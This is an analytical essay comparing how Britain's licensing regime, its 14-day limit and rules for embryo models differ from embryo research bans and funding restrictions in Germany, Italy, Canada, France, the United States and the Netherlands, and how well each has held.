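In July 2024, PET and the University of Cambridge published a code of practice for embryo models, developed with scientists, lawyers and ethicists. Under the code, researchers submit their plans to an oversight committee, which also keeps a register of projects. Researchers must not place a human embryo model in the womb of a woman or an animal, or try to grow one into a viable being in the laboratory. The code sets no general time limit. Each team proposes how long it needs to keep its models and must justify that period to the committee.

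Like the Voluntary Licensing Authority of 1985, the committee depends on scientists' concern for their reputations and grants. But the earlier body could hold everyone to the same 14-day limit, while the new committee has to judge each proposal on its merits. Case-by-case review suits models that differ as much as a gastruloid and a blastoid, but it makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the committee has ever restrained anyone.

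A voluntary code cannot bind a private company that doesn't seek grants or publish papers. The Nuffield Council called for legislation in November 2024 (Moran, 2024, *UK bioethics council seeks updated regulations for embryo models*). Most participants in the 2023 dialogue also wanted models regulated, though they welcomed the research. The Authority put the matter to its members for decision on 22 January 2025 (HFEA, 2025, *Authority meeting*). Any change would need a new Act or amendments to the present one, so it has had to wait along with the other proposed reforms.

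### Which features should matter?

A law on embryo models has to say which structures it covers. The simplest test is origin, which would exempt anything that began without fertilisation. Parliament has already rejected that exemption for clones, which are made without sperm and could in principle become children.

Many people think an embryo is special because of its potential to become a person, and a speaker at PET's conference in 2024 defended this view (PET's *What is the embryo's special status in law*). A rule based on potential would exempt gastruloids and cover any model that could grow into a baby. But nobody could test a human model's potential directly, because putting one in a womb is unlawful. MPs noticed the same difficulty in the Authority's policy on animal-human embryos. In 2023 Nicolas Rivron, Moris and colleagues suggested two indirect tests. Scientists would ask whether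 human models develop reliably and accurately to a later stage in the laboratory, and whether the equivalent models in animals, such as monkeys, produce live and fertile offspring. If the models passed both tests, the law would treat the human models as embryos.

This avoids an unlawful experiment, but leaves the decision until the technique nearly works. It also assumes that monkeys are a good guide to humans, though much of the case for research on human embryos is that animals are a poor guide. A structure's potential also depends on what scientists do to it. They could disable one gene so that no placenta can form, and the resulting model might develop a heart and a nervous system without ever having had the potential to be born.

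The International Society for Stem Cell Research instead based its 2021 guidelines on how complete a model was. "Integrated" models, which include the tissues that support an embryo, faced stricter review than models of the body alone. The society dropped this distinction in 2025 because the two kinds had become hard to tell apart. It now expects every three-dimensional model to have a scientific purpose, a defined endpoint and suitable oversight.

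Another approach is to regulate a structure by what it has developed, however it was made. For example, a law could forbid growing a model past the first sign of organised brain activity. This would protect the interests that a model could plausibly have, since a structure that feels nothing cannot suffer. People who value embryos for their potential or as a symbol of human life would find it much too permissive. If the limit were the primitive streak instead, the law would restrict gastruloids, which imitate some of what happens at the streak but which hardly anyone regards as embryos. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026) introduces a new ethical framework by Moris and colleagues.

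Parliament could first pass a short statute making it a crime to place any embryo model in a woman or an animal, whatever the model's moral status. This is the act that worries people most. The cloning Act of 2001 imposed a similar ban and passed in under three weeks. The harder questions about time limits and licences could wait for evidence about how far the models develop.

### Who has kept the limit at 14 days?

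The decade since 2016 is the first to provide any evidence about restraint. The limit has stayed in law and no British laboratory is known to have broken it, although many scientists openly want it changed. It is still uncertain how long they could grow embryos if Parliament allowed it, so this is a weaker test than if laboratories in another country were routinely growing embryos to day 20.

The Authority examined the arguments, publicly changed its mind and asked for the limit to be doubled to 28 days. If the 1990 Act had let the Authority set the limit, as it lets the Authority decide whether a project is necessary, British scientists could probably have applied to go beyond day 14 from the end of 2024. They can't, because Parliament made the limit an absolute prohibition that only Parliament can remove. Letting ministers raise the limit in small steps by regulations, as has been suggested,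 would therefore weaken it more than the move to 28 days itself, because each step would look minor and members could only accept or reject it.

The limit remains, however, because governments have had other business, not because Parliament reconsidered it and chose to keep it. The Commons similarly ran out of time for Powell's bill in 1985. Such delay preserves a limit whether or not it is still justified, and it has left embryo models without a law that nearly everyone involved says is needed.

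The Netherlands is a more deliberate example. On 10 November 2026 its Senate voted 38 to 35 to let scientists create embryos for research, which had been illegal, according to Infobae's *Países Bajos aprobó una ley que permite crear embriones humanos* (2026). The country's Health Council had recommended a 28-day limit three years earlier, but the new law still requires researchers to stop at 14 days.

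## Bans in other countries and how they held

Germany's Embryo Protection Act took effect on 1 January 1991, the year the Authority began licensing research in Britain. German legislators had considered the same science and banned the research altogether. France, the United States, Italy and Canada passed their own bans over the next thirteen years. These bans differ a good deal in what they forbid and who can make exceptions.

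| Law | What it forbids | Instrument | Exceptions that grew up | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Creating or using embryos for research | Criminal statute of 1990 | Imported stem cells (2002, widened in 2008); embryo testing for serious disease (2011) | In force |
| Italy | Research on embryos, unless it benefits the embryo itself | Statute of 2004 with criminal penalties | None for embryo research | In force |
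| Canada | Cloning, heritable genetic changes, most creation of embryos for research, growth past 14 days | Criminal statute of 2004 | None | In force |
| France | All experiments on embryos | Statute of 1994 | Temporary exceptions from 2004, permanent ones from 2011 | Replaced by authorisation in 2013 |
| United States, funding | Federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos | Clause in the yearly budget since 1996 | Stem cells that others have already derived | Renewed each year |
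| United States, trials | Official review of trials that use embryos with heritable changes | Clause in the yearly budget since 2015 | None | Renewed each year |

### Germany's ban on embryo research

Germany's *Act for the Protection of Embryos* (1990) sets a prison term of up to three years for fertilising a human egg for any purpose except a pregnancy in the woman who supplied it. The same penalty applies to using an embryo for anything other than its own preservation, or growing one outside the body without intending a pregnancy. Cloning an embryo or altering its genes carries up to five years. No minister, agency or committee can authorise any of these acts.

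The German Act also limits the creation of spare embryos, the kind used in nearly all British embryo research. Doctors may transfer at most three embryos to a woman in one treatment cycle, and they may not fertilise more of her eggs than they may transfer in that cycle. This makes it a crime to produce the surplus that the three dissenters on the Warnock committee had feared.

Germany's ban has one exception for embryos themselves, which concerns treatment. In 2005 and 2006 a Berlin fertility doctor tested embryos for couples with inherited disorders, then reported himself to prosecutors. The Federal Court of Justice upheld his acquittal in July 2010. A year later the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, made embryo testing generally an offence but allowed it when a child is highly likely to have a serious genetic illness, or when the embryo would probably miscarry or be stillborn. An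 ethics committee must approve each case, and only approved centres may carry out the test. Britain regulates mitochondrial donation in much the same way, with approval for each case.

Nobody is known to have carried out destructive research on embryos in a German laboratory since 1991. German scientists have the skills to do it, and many would like to. Leopoldina's *Re-evaluating the protection of in vitro embryos in Germany* (2021), a statement by the country's academies of science, reported that researchers there had been able to contribute very little to the study of early human development.

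### Imported cells and the moving date

Germany's Embryo Protection Act did not mention stem cells that scientists abroad had already taken from embryos. In 2000 the researcher Oliver Brüstle asked the German Research Foundation to fund a project that needed such cells. Taupitz recounts in *The German Stem Cell Act* that some people read the omission as permission and others as an oversight. The foundation postponed its decision so that parliament could settle the matter.

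On 30 January 2002 the Bundestag voted to allow imports of embryonic stem cells only on terms meant to ensure that German research caused no further destruction of embryos. It rejected two other proposals, one to ban all imports and one to allow imports of cells from donated spare embryos after a commission had reviewed the project. The Bundestag's *Stem Cell Act* (2002) bans importing and using embryonic stem cells in principle, but sets out when an agency may permit it.

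The main condition was that scientists could import only cells derived before 1 January 2002, six months before the Act took effect, so that nobody would destroy embryos to supply German scientists. The cells had to come from embryos left over from IVF and given by unpaid donors. The research had to serve an important aim that scientists could not reach with animal cells or any other human cells. The Robert Koch Institute, the federal public health agency, decides on each application after a commission of scientists, doctors, ethicists and theologians gives its opinion. Using the cells without approval carries up to three years in prison.

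Germany thus forbids research on embryos and licenses research on the cells, for which Britain requires no research licence.

Taupitz, a law professor who opposed the cut-off date, describes how it began to work like a ban. Laboratories had grown the older cells on layers of animal cells, which made them unsafe for patients, and some had picked up genetic changes in culture. Many came with contracts that gave the foreign supplier a share in any results. Newer cells were freely available elsewhere, but a German who joined a project that used them risked prosecution. He also doubted that the date saved any embryos, because a line of stem cells can multiply for years and supply laboratories worldwide, so no particular embryo dies because of a German order.

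Defenders of the date said this misunderstood its purpose. A submission to a Bundestag hearing in 2007 argued that the date drew a general line between a past that nobody could change and a future in which Germany would have no part in killing embryos, and that it was never a convenient way to prove who had caused what. Kollek told members in 2008 that changing the date would not continue the 2002 compromise. This objection has some force, because if a parliament moves the date whenever scientists run short of cells, foreign laboratories can expect it to do so again.

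On 11 April 2008 the Bundestag voted 346 to 228 to move the cutoff date to 1 May 2007. Until then German scientists had had access to only about 40 cell lines (Stafford, 2008, *Germany liberalises law on stem cell research*). The Progress Educational Trust described the result as a compromise between removing the restriction and ending the research. Annette Schavan, the research minister, said the change would preserve the "small corridor for research" that the 2002 law had opened (quoted in ENN, *German lawmakers ease limits on stem cell research*). Parliament also clarified that the Stem Cell Act's penalties apply only to cells inside Germany.

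Germany has not moved the cut-off date since. This counts against the fear that one change would lead to another, though German scientists now work under a cut-off that is nearly twenty years old.

The exception has become routine. The federal government's November 2025 report to parliament (Bundesregierung, 2025) counts 191 permits from July 2002 to the end of 2023, of which 134 were still in force. About 100 research groups at 52 institutions held at least one. The agency appears to have approved every application it decided in 2022 and 2023.

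One of those permits went to the Max Planck Institute for Molecular Genetics in Berlin in April 2022. Its scientists planned to grow blastoids, which are models of a week-old embryo, from embryonic stem cells and find out whether human development can pause at that stage, as it does in many other mammals. Germany therefore licensed research on embryo models even though it forbids all research on embryos. The institute needed a permit because its stem cells came from embryos, and a team using only reprogrammed skin cells would not have needed one.

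### Calls for reform in Germany

Bettina Stark-Watzinger, a research minister from the liberal Free Democrats, wanted more research on both embryos and stem cells and called the legal framework out of date, according to *Ministerin will mehr Forschung an Embryonen und Stammzellen*. Her ministry held a conference on this in October 2023. A survey of 2,500 people that August, commissioned by the German Stem Cell Network, found a clear majority in favour of research on spare embryos. The network represents stem cell scientists, so it had an interest in the result. The Free Democrats left the government in November 2024 without changing the law.

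Pressure to relax German law has continued. On 20 May 2026, the country's main research organisations wrote to the Bundestag and the research ministry that the law restricts work with embryonic stem cells more tightly than almost any other in Europe and often leaves scientists with outdated cells (Allianz der Wissenschaftsorganisationen's *Modernisierung der Regelungen für embryonale Stammzellforschung* (2026)). They asked for changes to the Stem Cell Act, a smaller change than ending the ban on embryo research.

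Leopoldina's *Reproductive Medicine in Transition* describes a separate political initiative to lift the ban on egg donation in Germany's 1990 Act. Fertility patients are an obvious constituency for that proposal, since German clinics carried out about 131,800 treatment cycles in 2024. Embryo research has no comparable group of patients waiting for it.

### Italy's Law 40

Italy had few rules on fertility treatment until February 2004, when parliament passed Law 40. Article 13 allows research on an embryo only if it aims to protect that embryo's own health and development. The law also barred doctors from producing more than three embryos at a time and required them to transfer all the embryos at once. Doctors could not freeze embryos, use donated eggs or sperm, or treat fertile couples who wanted to avoid passing on a genetic disease.

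Opponents forced a referendum in June 2005 to repeal parts of the law, including the limits on research. Italian referendums count only if more than half the electorate votes. The Catholic bishops urged people to stay at home, and about a quarter turned out, so the vote was invalid.

Patients then took the law apart in the courts. Malvasi (2017) lists the main decisions of the Constitutional Court:

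- In 2009 it struck down the three-embryo limit and the duty to transfer every embryo at once, which also made freezing lawful when a transfer would endanger the woman's health.
- In 2014 it struck down the ban on donated eggs and sperm.
- In 2015 it allowed fertile couples with serious genetic diseases to have treatment, and with it embryo testing.

Italy's ban on embryo research survived two challenges. One was *Parrillo v. Italy*, in the European Court of Human Rights. Adelina Parrillo had five embryos in storage when her partner died in a bombing in Iraq in 2003, and she wanted to donate them to science. She argued that the ban violated her rights to a private life and to her possessions. The court ruled against her in August 2015, finding that embryos are not possessions and that donating them was not a particularly important aspect of her identity. It also found no European consensus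 that Italy had to follow, since 17 of the 40 states it had information on allowed such research in some form.

The other case came from a couple in Florence with nine frozen embryos. Five carried the gene for exostosis, a disease that causes bony growths, and the clinic could not test the other four. The couple wanted scientists to use the embryos to study the disease. In *Judgment No. 84 Year 2016*, the judges of the Italian Constitutional Court called the conflict "a tragic choice" and said parliament had to make it. They reasoned that a court could not simply replace the ban, because someone would then have to decide which embryos scientists could use, for what aims, after how long in storage and with what renewed consent.

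Italy's Constitutional Court ruled the question of whether the ban on human embryo research was constitutional inadmissible, which leaves parliament free to keep the ban or end it. *The ban on human embryo research is upheld in Italy*, published by Gènéthique, a news site opposed to embryo research, incorrectly reported that the Court had declared the ban constitutional.

The judges treated patients and scientists differently because a patient's health is a right that they could weigh against the embryo's protection themselves, while the benefits of research are uncertain and belong to no particular person. As a result of their rulings, clinics can now create and freeze embryos that nobody will use. The law still forbids anyone to destroy or study these embryos, so they stay frozen indefinitely.

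Italy's Law 40 bans research using embryos but does not mention imported embryonic stem cells, so Italian scientists may work on those. In 2009 the government excluded such work from a public grant scheme, and three of the scientists affected went to court. No Italian laboratory is known to have broken the ban.

### Canada's bans without a licensing body

Canada tried to combine bans with licensing, as Britain had. *Assisted Human Reproduction Act (2004)*, an online history of the statute, describes it as the country's first law on reproductive technology and related research. The law made it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to clone a human embryo, keep one alive past the fourteenth day or make a genetic change that descendants could inherit. It was also a crime to create an embryo except to produce a child or to improve or teach fertility treatment. The law allowed "controlled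 activities", including research on spare embryos, under a licence from a new federal agency, Assisted Human Reproduction Canada.

Quebec challenged the licensing part of Canada's Assisted Human Reproduction Act but not the main prohibitions, and the Supreme Court of Canada's *Reference re Assisted Human Reproduction Act* (2010) lists only later sections among those it had to decide on. In Canada the federal parliament makes criminal law, while the provinces run hospitals and regulate medicine. Four judges thought the licensing rules supported the criminal bans and were valid. Four others thought the rules regulated ordinary medicine and were beyond the federal parliament's power. The ninth agreed partly with each side, and his vote decided the case. JURIST's *Canada high court strikes down sections of federal fertility law* (2010) reports the outcome as a 4–4–1 ruling that power over clinics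 and embryo research belongs to the provinces.

The Canadian government closed its licensing agency in 2012. In six years the agency had issued no licences, because ministers never completed the regulations it needed. The criminal bans stayed in force. Research on spare embryos now depends mainly on federal rules on donor consent and on the public funding bodies' ethics policy, which does not bind companies that fund their own research.

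Canada's prohibitions outlasted its licensing system because of the federal constitution, so the outcome is little evidence of which kind of law works better. It does show that a ban needs less administration, because police and courts already exist to enforce a criminal offence. A licensing body needs regulations, staff, money and clear legal authority, and Canada's lacked at least two of these.

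The bans have also had drawbacks. Many Canadian scientists read the prohibition on heritable changes as covering any edit to an embryo, even one that will never be transferred. On that reading, a project like Niakan's would be a crime in Canada, and no official could permit it. The known enforcement of the Act has concerned payments. In 2013 a surrogacy consultant and her company became the first to be convicted under it, for paying surrogates and egg donors, and the court fined them $60,000.

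### France's move from ban to authorisation

France's 1994 bioethics law banned all experiments on embryos, though couples could agree to medical studies that did not harm the embryo. French legislators treat bioethics laws as provisional and review them every few years, which gave opponents of the ban regular chances to change it.

In 2004 the French parliament kept its ban on embryo research in principle but allowed exceptions for five years, for research likely to bring major therapeutic progress that no other method could achieve. A new body, the Biomedicine Agency, granted the exceptions. Parliament made the exceptions permanent in 2011. In August 2013 it dropped the ban and made embryo research lawful with the agency's authorisation.

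The change in wording mattered in court, even though the same agency had been approving the same kind of research for years. The Jérôme Lejeune Foundation, named after the geneticist whom supporters of Powell's bill had cited in 1985, challenged permit after permit. In 2012 an appeal court in Paris annulled one from 2008 because the agency had not shown that scientists lacked an equally effective alternative. When research is allowed only as an exception to a ban, the regulator has to justify each permit. The 2013 law made permits easier to justify, and its sponsors said openly that they wanted to give scientists legal security.

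Under the current law, which dates from August 2021, scientists who work on embryonic stem cells now only have to notify the agency. Parliament also lifted a ban on altering embryos' genes in the laboratory and wrote the 14-day limit into the statute. Creating embryos for research is still a crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. Parliament must review the whole law again by 2028, and the national ethics committee opened public debates on the revision in early 2026.

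Of these countries, France is the clearest case of a ban that did not last. French law changed in three steps over nineteen years, each starting from what the last had allowed. Someone who opposed embryo research in 1994 could reasonably say that the exceptions of 2004 led to the authorisations of 2013. But France has kept its prohibition on creating embryos for research through every revision.

### Three features of American law

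The United States has never made embryo research a federal crime. But since January 1996, Congress has attached a clause called the Dickey-Wicker amendment to the health department's yearly budget. The clause bars the department from funding the creation of embryos for research, or research that destroys embryos or puts them at more than a small risk.

Federal money had in practice been unavailable for longer than that. Government rules required an ethics board to review any proposal for research on IVF embryos, but the government let the board lapse in 1980, a year after it had arrived at a 14-day limit. Nobody could approve a grant until Congress removed the requirement in 1993.

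Scientists have mostly obeyed the funding ban, and the government has enforced it. In the mid-1990s the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of medical research, cut its ties with the geneticist Mark Hughes after finding that he had used its resources to test embryos. But the ban does not cover privately funded research. In 1998 James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin derived the first human embryonic stem cells with funding from the company Geron, in a laboratory separate from his federally funded work. Government lawyers concluded the next year that a stem cell is not an embryo, so the amendment allowed federal grants for work on cells that others had derived. Two scientists challenged that reading in 2009 and lost on appeal.

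US states decide how to regulate privately funded research. Louisiana and South Dakota forbid research that destroys embryos, while California's voters approved $3 billion for stem cell research in 2004 and another $5.5 billion in 2020. In most of the country, a scientist with private money may create, edit and destroy embryos without approval from any public authority. Brivanlou cultured embryos to the thirteenth day in New York, where Egli also did his base editing.

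The other budget clause concerns pregnancies. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must review any trial of a new medical product before it starts, and the trial may go ahead 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has used the clause to forbid the FDA to acknowledge an application that involves an embryo with a heritable genetic modification. The law treats the application as never received, so the 30-day period never starts and the trial cannot go ahead.

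This prevents any lawful trial of heritable editing, although no statute makes such editing a crime. It also covers mitochondrial donation. The committee that advised starting with male embryos published its report in February 2016, weeks after Congress had blocked such trials. A House subcommittee left the clause out of its draft budget in 2019, but the full committee restored it within a month. The two clauses have lasted 30 and 11 years, even though Congress must renew them every year and, unlike a permanent statute, either would lapse if Congress did nothing.

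### The embryo that went to Mexico

The first child born after spindle transfer was the son of a couple from Jordan, treated by John Zhang, who runs the New Hope Fertility Center in Manhattan. The clinic could not lawfully complete the treatment in the United States. The mother carried a mitochondrial fault that causes Leigh syndrome, a fatal disease of the nervous system. She had had four miscarriages, and two of her children had died, one at eight months and the other at six years.

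Zhang's team made five embryos by spindle transfer in New York. One developed normally, and the team froze it and sent it to the practice's branch in Mexico for transfer. The boy was born in April 2016, and the tissues the doctors tested had between 2% and 9% faulty mitochondrial DNA. His parents declined further tests unless he became ill.

News of the birth broke that September. Zhang told *New Scientist* that Mexico had "no rules". Legal scholars César Palacios-González and María de Jesús Medina-Arellano disputed this. They pointed out that Mexican health regulations allowed research on assisted reproduction only for infertility that doctors could not treat another way, and this woman could conceive.

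When Zhang carried out the procedure, the obstacle in the United States was the FDA's position, set out in letters to clinics in 2001, that such procedures needed its permission. People often say he was escaping the budget clause, but the child was born in April 2016, so the embryo was transferred in the summer of 2015, months before Congress passed the clause. In August 2017 the FDA wrote to Zhang that he could neither carry out the procedure in the United States nor export the embryos without approval, and that the law now prevented it from considering a request, but nobody prosecuted him.

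Zhang took one frozen embryo across a border, and few things in medicine are easier to move. The case also shows a weakness in the American arrangement, under which the FDA could object to what he had done but could not offer him a lawful way to do it. As a result, the agency could not set conditions on the safety data or the follow-up of the child.

### Has research moved abroad?

Scientists in countries with bans often warn that many researchers will leave. The best-known departure was that of Roger Pedersen, a stem cell researcher who moved from San Francisco to Cambridge in 2001, while the US government was deciding whether to fund work on embryonic stem cells. He gave Britain's more settled rules as one reason.

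The German government's 2025 report says that several foreign scientists turned down posts in Germany, chiefly because of the restrictions on embryos and stem cells, but it doesn't name them or say how many there were. The effect on collaboration is better documented. Jan Ellenberg, of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory in Heidelberg, told the 2023 conference that laboratories abroad wanted to use a microscopy method developed at his institute on human embryos. Scientists in Germany are not allowed to help them even with the technique, although the embryos would be in another country and the work would be legal there. In the 2000s, Peter Andrews of the University of Sheffield similarly complained to CORDIS, the European Union's research news service, that German and Italian law kept people with different skills from working together.

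The German ban limits outsourcing as well as research at home, because it makes helping with research abroad legally risky. It is stricter than the American funding ban, which lets the same scientist do the work in another room with non-federal money. The German ban also means that some research never happens, or happens later and with worse tools, and nobody can count the experiments lost or delayed in this way.

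There is little evidence that many scientists have moved abroad because of bans. A hundred German groups work on embryonic stem cells under permits, and most developmental biologists study animals. Patients travel more readily, and many Italian couples went to Spain and elsewhere for donated eggs while Law 40 prohibited egg donation. The companies that hope to sell heritable editing have also considered moving abroad to avoid bans.

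### The case for bans

Defenders of bans can point out that most are still in force. Germany's has lasted nearly 36 years and Italy's 22, under governments of both left and right. In Germany, the national academy, the main research organisations and a serving minister have all asked for the law to change, but the prohibition on using embryos remains. Scientists are able to do this research, and they say they want to, but they have obeyed the bans, so this counts as durable restraint as this history uses the term.

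Supporters of bans also argue that only a ban makes clear that an embryo's claim should not be weighed against others case by case. Anyone who asks whether an experiment on an embryo is necessary, they say, has already accepted that a good enough reason would justify it. Powell made the same objection to Warnock's plan in 1985. The Italian Constitutional Court supported this view of the embryo in a 2015 ruling, which it quoted the next year, saying that embryos "can certainly not be reduced to mere biological material".

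The hardest objection to answer concerns embryos that will perish anyway. The Florence couple's embryos were never going to be implanted, and critics of the Italian law say that using them to study a disease shows more respect for life than leaving them in a freezer. The ban's supporters answer that killing differs from letting die, and that parents cannot donate a child as if it were property. The Italian judges set out both positions at length without choosing between them. The distinction between killing and letting die is familiar in medicine, but it has less force in Italy, where the alternative to research is to keep the embryo frozen until it decays.

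They also argue that scientists who are uncertain what an embryo is should do something else, such as reprogramming adult cells. In a Bundestag motion against embryonic stem cell research, Hüppe (2008) claimed that ten years of work had produced no treatments or even trials in patients, and that reprogrammed cells now offered an alternative. He was partly right. Of the 49 trials of treatments based on either kind of cell that began worldwide in 2022 and 2023, 34 used reprogrammed cells, but the other 15 tested embryonic cells in patients. Scientists also cannot use reprogrammed cells to learn how an embryo itself develops.

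Critics accuse countries with bans of double standards because they forbid the research and then use the results. Taupitz notes that fertility treatment in Germany rests on knowledge from destructive embryo research elsewhere. He does not think using this knowledge is wrong, since producing something and benefiting from it are different acts, and he credits the Stem Cell Act with calming a bitter dispute. German patients have had IVF, and since 2011 embryo testing, without German scientists having to destroy an embryo to develop either. A ban is easier to keep when other countries do the research, which limits what the survival of these bans can prove. None of these five countries has had to keep a ban while its patients went without a treatment that only its own laboratories could have developed.

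## Whether licensing has restrained embryo research better than bans

Germany and Italy have kept their bans on embryo research, and Britain has kept its 14-day limit. A fair comparison must account for how hard people pushed against each. The table covers seven British limits and ten foreign ones.

| Limit | Year set | Crossing it became possible | Who pressed to cross it | Outcome by late 2026 |
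|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain: keeping an embryo past 14 days | 1990 | About 2016, though nobody has shown it | Embryologists, and the Authority from 2024 | Kept |
| Britain: five permitted research purposes | 1990 | 1998, with the first embryonic stem cells | Stem cell scientists | Widened in 2001 |
| Britain: changing an embryo's genes in research | 1990 | By 2005 | The Newcastle mitochondrial team | Read narrowly in 2005, repealed in 2008 |
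| Britain: mixing human and animal eggs and sperm | 1990 | Already possible | Hardly anyone | Opened to licensing in 2008 |
| Britain: pregnancy with a cloned embryo | 2001 | Unproven in humans | A few doctors abroad | Kept |
| Britain: pregnancy with an edited embryo | 2008 | 2018, in China | Companies abroad | Kept |
| Britain: pregnancy after mitochondrial donation | 2008 | About 2015 | Patients and the Newcastle team | Lifted in 2015 for serious disease; kept for infertility, though patients travel |
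| Germany: research on embryos | 1990 | Already possible | Scientists, the academies, a research minister | Kept |
| Germany: stem cells newer than a cut-off date | 2002 | Already possible | Stem cell scientists | Date moved once, in 2008 |
| Italy: research on embryos | 2004 | Already possible | Scientists, patients with frozen embryos | Kept |
| Italy: limits on fertility treatment | 2004 | Already possible | Patients | Evaded by travel, then mostly struck down |
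| France: all experiments on embryos | 1994 | Already possible | Scientists | Relaxed in 2004 and 2011, dropped in 2013 |
| Canada: creating embryos for research | 2004 | Already possible | Some scientists | Kept |
| Netherlands: creating embryos for research | 2002 | Already possible | Scientists | Senate voted to lift it in 2026 |
| United States: federal money for research that destroys embryos | 1996 | Already possible | Stem cell scientists | Kept, and avoided with private money |
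| United States: federal money for stem cells newer than a cut-off date | 2001 | Already possible | Stem cell scientists, patients' groups | Removed in 2009 |
| United States: trials of heritable changes | 2015 | About 2015 | Fertility doctors, new companies | Kept, though some look abroad |

Three of the seven British limits remain as first enacted, as do five of the ten foreign ones. This comparison is weak evidence, because the counts depend on how the laws are divided into rows. A more useful question is which of the surviving limits people had both the ability and the desire to cross.

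Few of Britain's limits have been tested, because hardly anyone there has wanted to clone a baby and no British clinic has had an editing method fit to use. The exceptions are the 14-day limit, which embryologists have come close to since 2016, and the part of the mitochondrial rule that excludes infertile patients. In Germany and Italy, scientists had the skill and the desire to do the banned research from the day the bans took effect. The evidence of restraint is therefore stronger for bans than for licensing. The bans also required more restraint, since German embryologists have to give up all research on embryos, not just research after day 14 as in Britain.

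### Law or political culture?

Countries differ in much more than their embryo laws. Sheila Jasanoff's *In the democracies of DNA* (2005) compares how Britain, Germany and the United States regulated abortion, assisted reproduction, stem cells and genetically modified crops. She concludes that each country's decisions across these issues reflect a lasting political culture.

Abortion is an example. By her account, Germany's Constitutional Court held that an embryo has full human dignity from the moment the nuclei of egg and sperm fuse. British law never tried to say what a foetus is, and left the decision on each abortion to two doctors. When the 1990 Act lowered the time limit for most abortions from 28 weeks to 24, hardly anyone debated the embryo's status. In *Borderlands of Life*, Jasanoff and Metzler followed the same three countries' treatment of IVF embryos over 25 years and traced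 the differences to constitutional ideas about what a state owes to human life. If they are right, Germans might have kept almost any strict law on embryos, and the choice between a ban and a licence would explain little.

Sarah Franklin gives a similar explanation for Britain in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019). She thinks British law has lasted because it rests on a bargain rather than an absolute principle. Scientists may do the research in exchange for "the very highest level of regulatory surveillance", overseen by Parliament and backed by criminal penalties. She contrasts this with Germany, where the law is rigid and public support for its principles is shrinking. But the German ban took effect in the same year as the British system and is still in force, so a law can apparently last without the public agreement that Franklin thinks Britain's depends on.

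British political culture did not lead straight to licensing either, and scholars might now be using it to explain a ban if Powell's bill had become law. Franklin draws on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, whose history of the embryo debate appeared in 1997. Mulkay pointed out that ministers appointed Warnock's committee as a conservative reaction against the reforms of the 1960s, led by anti-abortion groups, was gathering strength. Franklin found many of the committee's files. According to the British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*, they show that opponents of IVF, embryo research and surrogacy outnumbered supporters by 50 to one in the letters the committee received. The members read that figure on 9 November 1983 and by the end of the day had largely agreed to permit research up to a fixed limit. Fifteen months later the Commons voted for a ban by more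 than three to one.

Seven countries are also too few for firm conclusions, and they are not independent of one another, because the countries with bans have used results from countries without them. Adding more countries would not help much, because a survey of rules does not show whether anyone wanted to break them. For example, *The Treatment of Human Embryos Created through IVF*, by the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an American anti-abortion group, compares the rules in 16 countries and counts Poland with Germany and Italy among those that try to protect early embryos.

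Comparing two limits within one country is a better test, because the voters, churches and courts are the same for both. Germany kept its ban on embryo research but moved its cut-off date for stem cells. Italian judges struck down the limits on treatment but left the research ban in place. France dropped its general ban but never allowed scientists to create embryos for research.

In the United States, Congress has renewed its clause against federal funding for research that destroys embryos every year since 1996. *On Embryo-Destructive Research*, by Kheriaty, an opponent of such research, describes a further rule that President George W. Bush added in August 2001. Scientists could get federal grants for work on embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from lines that already existed on 9 August. More than sixty lines qualified at first. President Obama removed the rule by executive order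 in March 2009. The American cutoff date was easier to remove than Germany's very similar one because the president could do it alone. Germany's date was in a statute, and parliament moved it once and then left it in place.

### Testing the case for licensing

Supporters of licensing say that scientists with a lawful way to work have less reason to attack the remaining limits or leave the country. The table only partly supports this. Licensed British embryologists are the people who most want to go past day 14, because researchers who have watched an embryo develop to day 13 want to see what happens next. German scientists had no lawful way to study embryos, yet they obeyed the law and mostly stayed in Germany.

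The best evidence for the argument also comes from Germany, where about a hundred research groups work on imported stem cells. When the main research organisations wrote to parliament in 2026, they asked for newer cells but not embryos. Allowing some research seems to reduce the pressure to relax more distant limits, such as the one on using embryos, while increasing the pressure to relax the nearest one, in this case the limit on newer cells.

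Patients refused treatment at home have gone abroad for it under both licensing and bans. Jasanoff retells the case of Diane Blood, whose husband was dying of meningitis when doctors took his sperm at her request. He had not consented in writing or otherwise, so the British authorities would not let her use it. She won on appeal in 1997, because the lack of consent barred insemination only in Britain and European law entitled her to take the sperm elsewhere. She had two children after treatment in Brussels. Italian couples also went abroad for treatment under Italy's Law 40.

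A second argument is that a licensing body finds out what laboratories are doing. The Authority receives a yearly count of the embryos each project uses, whereas in most American states privately funded laboratories don't have to tell any public body how many embryos they destroy. But the Authority's information has gaps. In June, Lord Winston complained to the Lords that nobody could tell him how many frozen eggs were later fertilised or what became of the resulting embryos (Hansard, 2026). His complaint was about treatment, to which the Authority devotes far more staff and money than to research.

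Enforcing a ban also requires less information. An embryo growing in a German research laboratory is itself evidence of a crime, while a British inspector has to check whether the laboratory has a licence, whether the donor consented to that project and how old the embryo is.

Licensing is also supposed to cope with new techniques without a new statute. The Authority brought cloning, pronuclear transfer and animal-human embryos under its licences before Parliament acted, by interpreting the existing Act broadly. Opponents took the Authority or the government to court over two of the three. Nobody has yet interpreted the Act broadly enough to cover embryo models.

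The Act has also failed to keep up with changes in fertility clinics. HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026), a briefing for the same debate, cites Apricity, an online fertility business that closed suddenly in December 2024 and was outside the Authority's powers. The briefing adds that the Authority's way of regulating has not changed since 1990. Emily Jackson, the lawyer who called the model resilient in *The Legacy of the Warnock Report*, also warned that its tools were "designed for a very different age".

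Bans can cover new techniques too. The German Act of 1990 forbade altering an embryo's genes, so it applied to CRISPR without amendment. Licensing does better at permitting a new technique under supervision.

The last argument is that people accept controversial research more readily when they can see someone in charge of it. Franklin and Jackson (2024), in *The 14 day rule and human embryo research*, attribute the rule's influence partly to its attention to public expectations as well as to ethics and science. According to PET's review of the book, its lesson is that regulation works by building trust. Franklin said at a PET event that people seem willing to accept contentious projects because there has been so much consultation about them.

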